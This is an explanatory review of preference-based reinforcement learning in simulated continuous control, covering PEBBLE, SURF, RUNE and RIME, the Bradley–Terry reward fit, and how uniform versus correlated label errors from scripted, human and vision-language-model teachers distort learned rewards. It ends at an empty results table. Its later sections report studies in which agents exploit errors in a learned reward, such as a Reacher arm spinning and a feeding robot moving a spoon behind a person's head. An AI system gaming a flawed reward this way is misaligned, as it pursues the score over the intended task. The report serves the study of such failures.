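# Preference-based reinforcement learning under correlated label noise in continuous control

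## How does an agent learn from preferences, and where do wrong labels enter?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward function learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, a formula that gives a number to every step the agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula well. It is easier for someone to watch two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and pick the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns a reward function that fits many such choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward instead.

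The teacher, who picks the preferred clip, may be a person, a vision-language model or a program. Teachers make mistakes, which often depend on what the clips show. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) measured how such mistakes affect simulated robots in continuous control. In this setting, the agent sets real-valued quantities such as joint torques at every step rather than choosing from a short list of moves.

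Written rewards can fail even on standard benchmarks. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on the benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Using 200 comparisons that they labelled themselves, they got it to walk on both. A simulator's "true" reward is therefore only the reward by which researchers agree to score agents.

### The training loop

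PEBBLE is also the name of Lee and colleagues' algorithm, and most of the methods compared later build on its loop.

An agent that starts with no reward and acts at random reaches few states and does nothing coherent, so clips of it give a teacher little to judge. PEBBLE therefore spends the first 10,000 steps exploring without labels. At each step, the agent receives a bonus equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has already visited. The bonus is larger for unfamiliar states, so the agent visits a wider range of states (formally, the entropy of the states visited rises). The agent stores every step in a replay buffer.

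Next the algorithm cuts segments out of the buffer and chooses which pairs to send to the teacher. Lee and colleagues used 50-step segments for their locomotion tasks and tried three sampling rules. Uniform sampling takes pairs at random. Entropy sampling, their default, draws a large batch and keeps the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to fifty-fifty. Disagreement sampling uses the three reward models that PEBBLE trains from different random starting points. Each model predicts the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, and the rule keeps the pairs on which those predictions vary most.

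Suppose the three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and all predict 0.5 for another. Both averages are 0.5, but disagreement sampling picks the first pair because only its predictions vary. Either label on that pair will sharply contradict one of the models. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that draws an initial batch of pairs at random, computes the variance of the predicted preference across the three models, and queries the tenth with the highest variance.

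Lee and colleagues found that both uncertainty-based rules beat random choice on the four-legged Quadruped but gave no extra gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. The choice of rule also matters for labelling errors, because it determines which pairs the teacher judges. Entropy sampling picks pairs with a small learned margin, which is the absolute difference in summed learned reward between the two segments. If the learned reward is reasonably accurate, many of those pairs will also be nearly tied in true reward, and a fallible teacher is probably most likely to mislabel near-ties.

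A teacher then labels which of two segments is better. In Lee and colleagues' human experiments, each segment was a one-second video. Most experiments in this field instead use a scripted teacher, a program that sums the simulator's true reward over each segment and labels the one with the larger sum as better. For example, Cheetah is a two-legged runner whose true reward per step is its forward speed divided by ten, up to a limit of 10 metres per second. A 50-step segment at 6 metres per second sums to 30 and one at 5 metres per second sums to 25, so the scripted teacher labels the faster one as better. It would give the same label if the sums were 30 and 29.9, because the label doesn't record the size of the difference.

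### From labels to a reward

To fit the reward model, PEBBLE uses the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, and $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the two segments. Then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}},$$

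where $d$ is the learned sum for $\sigma^1$ minus the learned sum for $\sigma^0$. The label $y$ is 1 if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ and 0 if the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$. (PEBBLE also allows 0.5 for "equally good"; Li and colleagues drop such pairs.) Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) & \text{if } y = 1, \\ -\log\bigl(1 - P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\bigr) & \text{if } y = 0. \end{cases}$$

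Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the faster of the two Cheetah segments, $\sigma^1$, 0.30 per step and the slower one 0.26. Over 50 steps the sums are 15 and 13, so $d = 2$ and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the faster segment is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. With the correct label, the loss is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$. If the teacher picked the slower segment by mistake, the loss would be $-\log 0.12 \approx 2.13$. An untrained model that rates both segments equally has a loss of 0.69 with either label.

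The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' summed rewards, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predictions if the segments have equal length. Many reward functions therefore fit the same labels, which is partly why implementations squash the network's output into the range from −1 to 1. The summed rewards of two 50-step segments can still differ by up to 100, far more than the model needs to predict a label with near certainty.

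The agent trains on the reward model's outputs using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from both stored and new experience. Steps stored in the replay buffer have rewards computed by earlier versions of the model, so PEBBLE recomputes all of these rewards each time the model changes. Lee and colleagues found that this relabelling significantly improved performance on Quadruped, and that the exploration phase improved it further.

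The updated agent moves differently, so its new experience supplies new pairs to label. In the DeepMind Control runs, labelling sessions took place every 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes, until the label budget ran out. With 1,400 labels in all, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward in the three locomotion tasks. An earlier preference-based method, which the researchers reimplemented for comparison, used up to 2,100 labels and fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward.

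### What SURF and RUNE add

Labels take the most effort to collect, so SURF adds to them in two ways. First, it uses the reward model to label some of the many unlabelled pairs in the replay buffer. It takes the segment with the higher predicted probability as the winner, and keeps the label only when that probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.99 in most tasks and 0.999 in a few, including Cheetah. In the formula above, these thresholds correspond to learned margins of about 4.6 and 6.9, respectively. Second, SURF uses temporal cropping, which cuts slightly shorter, shifted pieces out of a labelled pair and keeps the label, assuming that a teacher would judge the pieces the same way.

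With error-free labels, this works well. In Window Open, a robot-arm task, Park and colleagues' method needed 400 labels to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, at 50 or 100. However, both techniques pass on errors. A cropped copy keeps the original's label even when that label is wrong. A reward model fitted to wrong labels can also cross the 0.99 threshold on pairs it ranks incorrectly, because the threshold removes only uncertain predictions.

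RUNE leaves the labels alone and changes where the agent goes. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, took the mean output of the three reward models as the reward and added a bonus proportional to their standard deviation:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t \, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t.$$

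The bonus draws the agent towards states and actions on which the three models disagree, where the teacher has probably given little guidance, so that later pairs will include them. The bonus is small: with $\beta_0 = 0.05$ and outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it adds between 0.01 and 0.02 to a mean of 0.5. It also fades, with its weight halving about every 7,000 steps at a decay rate $\rho$ of 0.0001. RUNE uses disagreement to influence which clips the agent generates, whereas disagreement sampling uses the same kind of signal to choose among existing clips.

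Limited evidence favors RUNE. In Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 0.8 ± 0.4 for PEBBLE and 1 ± 0 for PEBBLE with RUNE, using 10,000 labels and five runs per method. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give 0.8 ± 0.4, so a single run may account for the whole difference.

The benchmark experiments for all three algorithms used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes, and none of the algorithms has a step for detecting wrong labels. Li and colleagues later tested them on corrupted labels alongside RIME, a method designed to detect and filter such labels.

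### The six tasks

Li and colleagues' robots come from two simulated benchmarks. Both are still in regular use; *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), for example, uses 39 tasks from one and 50 from the other. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, a collection of physics-based control problems with a common scoring scheme. Each step earns a true reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the episodic return, the true reward summed over an episode, lies between 0 and 1,000 in every task. The agent observes a list of numbers describing the robot's body, such as joint positions and velocities, and outputs a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that drive its joints.

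Walker-walk rewards a planar two-legged figure for keeping its torso upright and high enough and for moving forward. Cheetah-run rewards only speed. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the Quadruped-walk reward as an uprightness term multiplied by a forward-speed term, so a robot lying on its back earns almost nothing even if it slides quickly. Quadruped is by far the largest of the three bodies, with 78 observation values and 12 controls according to *Proto Successor Measure* (2024).

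The second benchmark, *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table. In Button-Press the arm has to press a button, in Sweep-Into it has to sweep an object into a hole, and in Hammer it has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. In every task the agent observes 39 numbers: the position of the hand, how far the gripper is open, the position and orientation of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the goal position (set to zero when the task hides it). It controls four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the force of the gripper. The reward combines terms for parts of the task, such as reaching, grasping and placing, and ranges from 0 to 10 per step, where 10 means the task is solved.

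| Task | Observed numbers | Controlled numbers | True reward per step | Labels in Li and colleagues' runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-walk | 24 | 6 | 0 to 1 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah-run | 17 | 6 | 0 to 1 | 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk | 78 | 12 | 0 to 1 | 4,000 |
| Button-Press | 39 | 4 | 0 to 10 | 20,000 |
| Sweep-Into | 39 | 4 | 0 to 10 | 20,000 |
| Hammer | 39 | 4 | 0 to 10 | 80,000 |

Li and colleagues describe their label counts in two ways. The main text gives 1,000 and 4,000 as the number of queries "at every learning step", but the appendix lists the same figures as "feedback" beside batches of 100 and 400, and describes labelling that continues until a maximum budget runs out. If these figures are totals, each run has ten labelling sessions in the DeepMind Control tasks and 200 in the Meta-World tasks. At a noise rate of 10%, meaning that 10% of labels are flipped from the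 true preference, a Walker run would then contain about 100 wrong labels and a Hammer run about 8,000.

Scores from the two benchmarks do not share a scale. PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE report Meta-World results as success rates, the share of attempts that complete the task. Li and colleagues report episodic return, which runs into the thousands on Meta-World and gives a robot arm partial credit for getting close to completing the task. Comparing Meta-World scores across papers is also risky because *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found numerous undocumented changes to the benchmark since its release, enough to prevent fair comparison of algorithms.

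### Where the errors enter, and two kinds of error

Wrong labels enter the loop only when the teacher compares two segments, but they affect every later stage. PEBBLE keeps all labelled pairs and refits the reward model on the whole set each time, so an error from the first session stays in the training data. It then uses the refitted model to relabel every step in the replay buffer, including steps that no teacher saw. Training on these rewards changes the agent's behaviour, which produces the next segments to be compared. The agent never observes the true reward, which researchers use only to evaluate the agent.

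Under uniform noise, every pair has the same probability of being labeled wrongly. A race official who occasionally writes the winner's name in the wrong column, however close the race, produces this kind of noise. Under correlated noise, the probability depends on the states or actions in the pair, as when an official judges finishes by eye and errs only when two runners cross the line almost together. Li and colleagues call this feature-dependent noise and express both kinds through one function, the probability of a flip given the pair, which is constant when the noise is uniform.

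The noise rate alone does not show whether errors are spread uniformly or concentrated on near-ties. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 250 of the pairs are near-ties, uniform noise would mislabel about 50 of the near-ties, and correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by roughly four to one among pairs of every kind. If all 200 errors instead fell on the near-ties, 80% of the labels there would be wrong and the other 750 pairs would have no errors.

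Correlated errors can also occur on pairs that are not near-ties. One of Li and colleagues' two motivating pictures shows two segments that look alike, which a teacher will struggle to rank. In the other, the segments differ in a small but important detail, a football that is barely visible. A teacher who overlooks the ball can mislabel the pair even when the margin in true reward is large.

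## What does a wrong label do to the learned reward?

A wrong label pushes the reward model to rate the worse of two segments higher. Correct labels on the same pair and on similar pairs push the other way. The learned reward depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs they are on.

### Errors that strike every pair equally

Let $P$ be the probability that a teacher who makes no slips prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$, and let each label then flip with probability $e$, whatever the pair shows. The recorded label favours $\sigma^1$ in two cases: the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ and the label does not flip, or the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ and it does. Adding the two gives the observed preference probability:

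$$Q = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

$$Q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac12\right).$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a true preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.56. Both stay above 0.5, and the order of every pair is unchanged. At 50%, every probability becomes exactly 0.5 and the labels carry no information. Above 50%, the order of every pair reverses.

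Reward differences shrink too, because the reward model has to match $Q$ rather than $P$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learned margin that produces a probability $Q$ above one half is $\log\frac{Q}{1-Q}$. For a pair with $P = 0.99$, 20% noise cuts the margin by about 70%, from 4.6 to 1.35. For a pair with $P = 0.6$, it cuts the margin by about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.24. This uneven compression can change how an agent trades one large gain against several small ones, whereas multiplying the whole reward function by a positive constant would not change which behaviour scores highest.

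The scripted teacher in most experiments always prefers the segment with the higher true reward, so $P$ is 0 or 1. Without noise, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best fit, because a wider margin always lowers the loss. Uniform noise of 20% gives every pair $Q = 0.8$, which a margin of 1.39 fits exactly, whether the true rewards are 30 and 25 or 30 and 29.9.

### Errors that depend on the pair

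For correlated noise, replace the constant $e$ with a flip rate $f(x)$ that depends on the pair $x$:

$$Q(x) = \bigl(1-2f(x)\bigr)P(x) + f(x).$$

Li and colleagues define their faulty teachers with this formula and assume that swapping the two segments leaves the flip rate unchanged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan had already derived the formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) for any task with two possible labels, such as telling one handwritten digit from another.

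The 50% limit now applies to each pair separately. A pair keeps its order in the learned reward if its own flip rate is below 50% and reverses if the rate is above 50%, whatever the noise rate over the whole data set. A teacher who cannot tell two segments apart and guesses has a flip rate of 50%. The rate exceeds 50% only if something in the segments misleads the teacher into choosing the worse one.

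If no pair reaches 50%, the best possible classifier is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones, and Menon and colleagues bound the price of learning from the noisy ones. Take a classifier's excess error, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible classifier. Its excess error on clean labels is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2\rho_{\max}}$$

times its excess error on noisy labels, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate of any pair. Uniform noise of 20% gives a factor of 1.7. Correlated noise that also averages 20% but reaches 45% on some pairs gives a factor of 10. This is a worst case, and a second bound in the same paper is milder when high flip rates are rare.

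Errors on near-ties can be useful. Suppose a teacher who otherwise always picks the segment with the larger true reward makes errors at a rate of $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the true margin. The pair with rewards of 30 and 29.9 then gets a wrong label 47.5% of the time, and the pair with 30 and 25 only 0.7% of the time. These are the probabilities of a Bradley–Terry teacher. Menon and colleagues point out this case for logistic regression. Because the error rate depends on the margin, the reward model can learn from the errors how far apart the segments are, which it can't learn from error-free labels. A reward model that fits all these labels as given makes the correct assumption about its teacher, and flipping the wrong labels back would destroy the information about the margins.

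Errors on clear pairs do the opposite. Suppose the true preference for the segment with the barely visible football is 0.95, but the teacher's label flips 40% of the time. The observed preference is then 0.59. For a less important difference that everyone can see, a true preference of 0.7 and a flip rate of 5% give an observed preference of 0.68. Neither preference reverses, but the reward model learns that the visible difference matters more than the ball.

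Menon and colleagues also proved that noise cannot cause this kind of swap if it is highest where the true preference is closest to fifty-fifty and decreases on either side. They tested such noise on images of the digits 6 and 7, after discarding images near the boundary between the two, and scored the results on clean labels. Accuracy stayed high until the average flip rate came close to one half. A simple linear model classified 98.7% of test images correctly when 16% of training labels were wrong, 94.5% at 30% and 68.7% at 45%. Isotron, an algorithm that also learns how scores translate into probabilities, reached 98.6%, 95.7% and 80.9% at the same noise rates.

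Menon and colleagues state that the 50% rule generally requires a learner that can fit any function of $x$. A reward model cannot fit each pair separately, because its predictions for all pairs must come from one reward function.

### One reward shared by three pairs

Suppose a teacher compares segments A, B and C, whose true order is A, B, C. Each of the three pairs gets 100 labels, and 60 of the 300 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 20%. The reward model assigns one number to each segment.

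The best Bradley–Terry fit is the one that predicts, for each segment, as many wins as the labels record. With the errors spread evenly, A wins 80 of its 100 comparisons with B and 80 of its 100 with C. Fix B at 0; by symmetry A sits at some value $x$ and C at $-x$. With $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, the condition for A is

$$s(x) + s(2x) = 0.8 + 0.8,$$

and the solution is $x \approx 0.97$. Taken alone, each pair calls for a margin of 1.39. But two margins of 1.39 would put A 2.77 above C and predict that A wins 94% of those comparisons, when the labels say 80%. The fit settles in between.

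Now move the same 60 errors around.

| Where the 60 wrong labels fall | Fitted rewards | Top segment | True reward lost by choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 on each pair | A 0.97, B 0, C −0.97 | A | None |
| All on A–C | A 0.58, B 0, C −0.58 | A | None |
| All on B–C | A rises without limit, C is 0.41 above B | A | None |
| All on A–B | C falls without limit, B is 0.41 above A | B | The gap between A and B |
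| 45 on A–B, 15 on A–C | B is 0.09 above A, C is 2.5 below A | B | The gap between A and B |

("Without limit" is a property of the bare formula, and arises when a segment wins or loses every comparison. A network whose output stays between −1 and 1 stops at its ceiling or floor.)

When all the errors fall on A–C, 60% of the labels on that pair favour C, but the reward model still ranks A above C. The model gives each item a single number, so it cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and the 200 correct labels on the other two pairs outweigh the errors. Sharing one reward function therefore corrects the ranking of A–C even though its error rate is above the 50% limit.

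The last row goes the other way. A wins 55 of 100 comparisons with B and 85 of 100 with C, and B wins all its comparisons with C. Most labels on every pair are correct, yet B comes out on top. Because each pair has the same number of labels, the fitted order follows the total number of wins, and B has 145 to A's 140. Writing $f_{AB}$ for the share of wrong labels on A–B, and so on, A stays above B only if

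$$2f_{AB} + f_{AC} < 1 + f_{BC}.$$

An error on A–B counts twice because it takes a win from A and gives one to B. Errors on A–C also lower A relative to B, and errors on B–C raise A relative to B.

If a reversed preference leads an agent to produce B instead of A, the agent loses the true difference in reward between them. If A and B are a near-tie with rewards of 30 and 29.9, the loss is 0.1, even if every label on the pair is wrong. If A has the football and B lacks it, the loss may be most of the task's reward. Near-tie errors therefore do little harm to a final choice among segments, although many small reversals can add up over a long episode.

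The B–C error is harmless only if the agent can also reach A. Early in training, the agent may only manage behaviour like B or C, and a reward that is higher for C then steers it away from B, the better of the two. If the agent has to improve on B to reach A, it may never get there.

The reward model scores single steps rather than whole segments, so a wrong label on one pair changes the reward of every segment with similar states. If the teacher overlooks the ball when labeling some pairs, the resulting errors lower the reward for being near the ball in every segment.

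### Random scatter and bias

Suppose the flip rate on a pair is 20%. With five labels, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. With 25 labels, this falls to about 0.04%. If the flip rate is 60%, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with five labels, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. Additional labels reduce the first problem and make the second worse, in the sense that the wrong answer becomes more certain. (A teacher in these experiments rarely sees exactly the same pair twice, but the reward model pools similar pairs to much the same effect.)

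Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write this split out for language models trained on labels from another model. The quantity at stake is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the network. If it comes from $N$ such labels alone, its mean squared error is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N},$$

where $B$ is the bias, the average distance from the correct direction, and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance from one label to the next. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows. The first does not contain $N$.

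Label errors can leave a bias even when they are independent of one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider people who label text under stress. If stress shifts each person's judgement independently and around zero, averaging tends to remove the effect. If it persistently shifts judgements in one direction, the bias remains, even when the labellers' states are independent. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data. The same statistical point applies to robots. Even if each label flip is an independent draw, the reward model still learns a bias when flips are more common on pairs that show a particular feature.

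Correlated noise does not always bias the learned reward. The near-tie teacher with logistic errors makes highly correlated mistakes, but they cause no bias under the Bradley–Terry model. Bias arises when the errors differ from those built into the reward model.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a small mismatch of this kind can produce a large error in a reward inferred from demonstrations, where a person performs the task instead of comparing clips. Their learner assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions. They measured the mismatch between the assumed and actual demonstrator with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.

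Hong and colleagues' first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any data set and any tolerance, however small. It shows that some demonstrator stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every state, yet leads to inferred reward parameters whose squared distance from the true ones is more than half the maximum possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator who deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data set. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen by accident, which seems right, because the deviation would have to be chosen in advance to match the data.

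The second theorem rules out such constructions by assuming that the log-probability of an action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which gives it a single, well-defined peak. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average divergence, where $c$ measures how sharp the peak is. In experiments with simulated demonstrators who had mistaken beliefs about the physics, the reward error grew at most linearly with the divergence, both in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a distant landing pad. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the learner's model of these players became more accurate.

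This result is encouraging but applies only partly here, because a neural network's parameters do not in general satisfy the concavity assumption. The theorem also bounds the size of the reward error but not its direction. Depending on that direction, the same 60 wrong labels in the three-segment example either do no harm or cause a loss equal to the whole gap between A and B. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the agent's performance, because some environments amplify small differences between rewards.

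### How an agent finds the errors

An agent that maximises the learned reward moves towards the behaviour the reward model rates highest, and a behaviour can be rated highly because it is good or because its reward is overestimated. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good, and the learned reward of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated one is overrated by about 2.5 on average. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the standard deviation and reduce the average overrating to about 1.25. But a bias in favour of some feature would remain, and the agent would pursue that feature.

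Tien, He and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on perfect labels suffer from causal confusion, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes as a model's reliance on spurious correlations in its training data. For *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), they took an agent trained on the true reward and mixed in random actions at six rates, from none to all, to obtain 324 episodes of varying quality. A scripted teacher labelled all 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to these labels, trained a new agent on it for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

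| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher (move a fingertip to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on an arm) | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing agent than for the successful one, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the learned reward was 45.0 for the failing agent and 3.4 for the successful one, while the true reward was −42.7 and −5.6. The failing Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement went with slightly higher reward in the training episodes, and the agent reached speeds that those episodes never contained. In Feeding, the spoon nearly always approached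 from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. The agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Tien and colleagues then added labelling errors. One noisy teacher flipped 10% of labels at random. Another, called Stochastic, drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true reward, so its errors fell mainly on near-ties. It mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Agents trained with either teacher performed worse than those trained with the error-free teacher, even though the reward model learned from Stochastic's labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as the one learned from error-free labels.

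The Stochastic errors did damage even though the Bradley–Terry model allows for them, because the theory covers only pairs like those in the training data and the damage occurred on other states. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ignores differences that cannot affect the best behaviour. In Feeding, on the states used to train the reward model, noisy labels gave a reward slightly closer to the truth than clean labels did (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the agents visited during their own training, noisy labels gave a reward further from the truth (0.164 against 0.130).

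Noise also tended to drive the agent further from the reward model's training data. In Feeding with the Stochastic teacher, the divergence between the states and actions in that data and those in the agent's own training rose from 4.7 to 13.2. When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles, it rose only from 7.0 to 8.0, so label errors seem to do more harm when the reward model can use irrelevant features to fit them. In Reacher, the divergence rose with 7,140 labelled pairs but fell slightly with 52,326. Each condition had only three runs, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

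More noisy labels did not help either. Increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 barely changed the share of errors, which was 2.7% and 2.9%, and performance appeared to get worse. The number of labels rose more than sevenfold, but the number of episodes rose less than threefold, from 120 to 324. The added episodes came from the same mixture of trained and random actions, so the reward model probably learned little from them about spinning arms or spoons behind heads.

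A simple true reward offers some protection against learning a misleading one. In HalfCheetah, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model can observe directly. Training on 780 labels still produced a misleading reward, but with 52,326 labels, the learned reward correctly rated the expert above the new agent. The new agent still scored badly, apparently because reinforcement learning failed. Cheetah-run in Li and colleagues' experiments has a similar reward, so it is probably less exposed to this problem than the robot-arm tasks, whose rewards combine several terms.

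These experiments fixed the labels before the agent started training. PEBBLE and similar methods keep collecting labels during training, so if the agent discovers that spinning earns a high learned reward, the teacher will soon be shown clips of spinning. A teacher who errs at random will label most of these clips correctly, and the refitted reward model will stop rewarding the spin. If the teacher's errors depend on the feature that the agent is exploiting, the new clips will get the same wrong labels as the old ones, and the reward model's mistake will grow as more data is collected. Labeling stops when the label budget runs out, but the agent continues to train on the last reward model.

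## What errors do people and vision-language models make?

Researchers have more often measured how frequently real teachers mislabel pairs than which pairs they mislabel. Both measurements depend on what counts as an error, which in these studies usually means a label that disagrees with a hand-written reward function.

### Five students and a backflip

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the filtering algorithm that Li and colleagues later tested. Most of its experiments used scripted teachers, but in one the researchers asked five students to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The students came from unrelated majors and had no background in robotics, and the researchers told them only the goal.

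Each student taught two agents at once, one running RIME and the other PEBBLE, with 100 labels per agent in sessions of 10. At every session both programs paused and saved their clips as short animations. The researchers shuffled the pairs, so the students did not know which agent they were judging. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with a backflip reward that experts had written by hand, compared with the 50% expected from random labels.

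The working conditions may explain some of this. Each student spent about five minutes labelling, or about three seconds per pair if that covers 100 pairs, and half that if it covers both agents' 200. The agents were learning from scratch, so many early clips probably contained no backflip. If Hopper topples in one clip and bounces in the other, the experts' formula still ranks the clips, perhaps by a slight rotation that a beginner has no reason to notice. Cheng and colleagues used disagreement sampling in their experiments, so the students may also have seen harder pairs than random sampling would have given them.

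Calling all these labels errors assumes that the experts' formula defines a good backflip. A student might care about a clean landing, while the formula rewards fast rotation. The same problem arose with the one-legged Walker, where anyone who preferred the two-legged gait would have been counted as wrong whenever the hopping clip earned more of the benchmark's reward.

We can separate mistakes from a different idea of the task by checking how often the students agree with one another. Suppose each student's labels differ from the formula's on 40% of pairs.

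| What lies behind the 40% | How often two students would agree |
| --- | --- |
| Independent slips, equally likely on every pair | 52% |
| Coin-toss guesses on the 80% of pairs that are near-ties, no errors elsewhere | 60% |
| A shared idea of a backflip that differs from the experts' | Up to 100% |

We can't distinguish between these using Cheng and colleagues' data, because each student labelled clips from their own two agents and no two students judged the same pairs.

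The trained agents give a hint. With 100 labels, RIME learned to do several backflips in a row, so whatever the students were judging, it led to roughly the intended behaviour. In a separate test on Cheetah, Cheng and colleagues considered RIME to have failed with 40% uniform noise, even after they raised the number of labels to 10,000. The students' disagreements were therefore probably less harmful than random flips at the same rate would have been. (Hopper and Cheetah are different tasks, and a backflip may simply be easier to learn from poor labels.)

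RIME also did significantly better than PEBBLE with the same students. Unlike PEBBLE, RIME has a filter and starts training the reward model before any labels arrive. When Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME one at a time, they found that this early start was crucial on Walker, where labels were scarce. The Hopper agents had even fewer labels, so the early start, rather than the filter, may account for much of the gain.

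### Crowd labels for control tasks

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected a much larger set of human labels. They built a labelling platform on which crowdworkers judged behaviour in 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps. They wanted to replace the scripted teacher, which they describe as simulating an expert who can give unlimited feedback. Agents trained on the crowd labels performed competitively with those trained on well-designed manual rewards.

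That result is encouraging for human teachers, but Yuan and colleagues had filtered the labels twice to reduce noise. It shows what an agent can learn from cleaned crowd labels, but gives little indication of how often the crowd was wrong before filtering.

Yuan and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, who collected small batches of labels from experts and found that they often disagreed with scripted labels. If experts often disagree with the script too, a lack of training can't fully explain why the students in the Hopper study did. The remaining disagreement could come from near-ties, which are hard for anyone to judge, or from a scripted reward that leaves out something people care about.

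Yuan and colleagues' platform lets labellers compare two clips separately on several attributes, such as speed, stride length and posture, instead of giving one overall verdict. This could help distinguish misperception from a difference in preference. For example, a labeller may agree with the simulator about which robot is faster but still prefer the slower one for its posture.

### How a vision-language model labels a pair

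A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it can be used to judge which of two pictures is closer to a goal. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-stage procedure for this that later work has adopted. A program draws two images at random from the agent's experience and prompts the model to describe each one and say whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The program then copies the model's answer into a second prompt, which requests only a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no discernible difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest, using PEBBLE's loop.

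Wang and colleagues regard the raw scores that vision-language models give to single images as noisy and inconsistent, so they ask the models for comparisons instead. However, each segment being compared is only one image long. A still picture of a pole on a cart shows the pole's angle but not whether it is falling, and a picture of a robot arm doesn't show how the arm reached its position.

Li and colleagues adapted these prompts for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They chose two tasks in which an image shows progress reasonably well. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Soccer, a Meta-World task, a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. They recorded the noise rate in each model's labels and trained an agent on them. For comparison, they trained agents on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. Higher returns are better, and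 CartPole returns are negative.

| Task | Model | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise at the same rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
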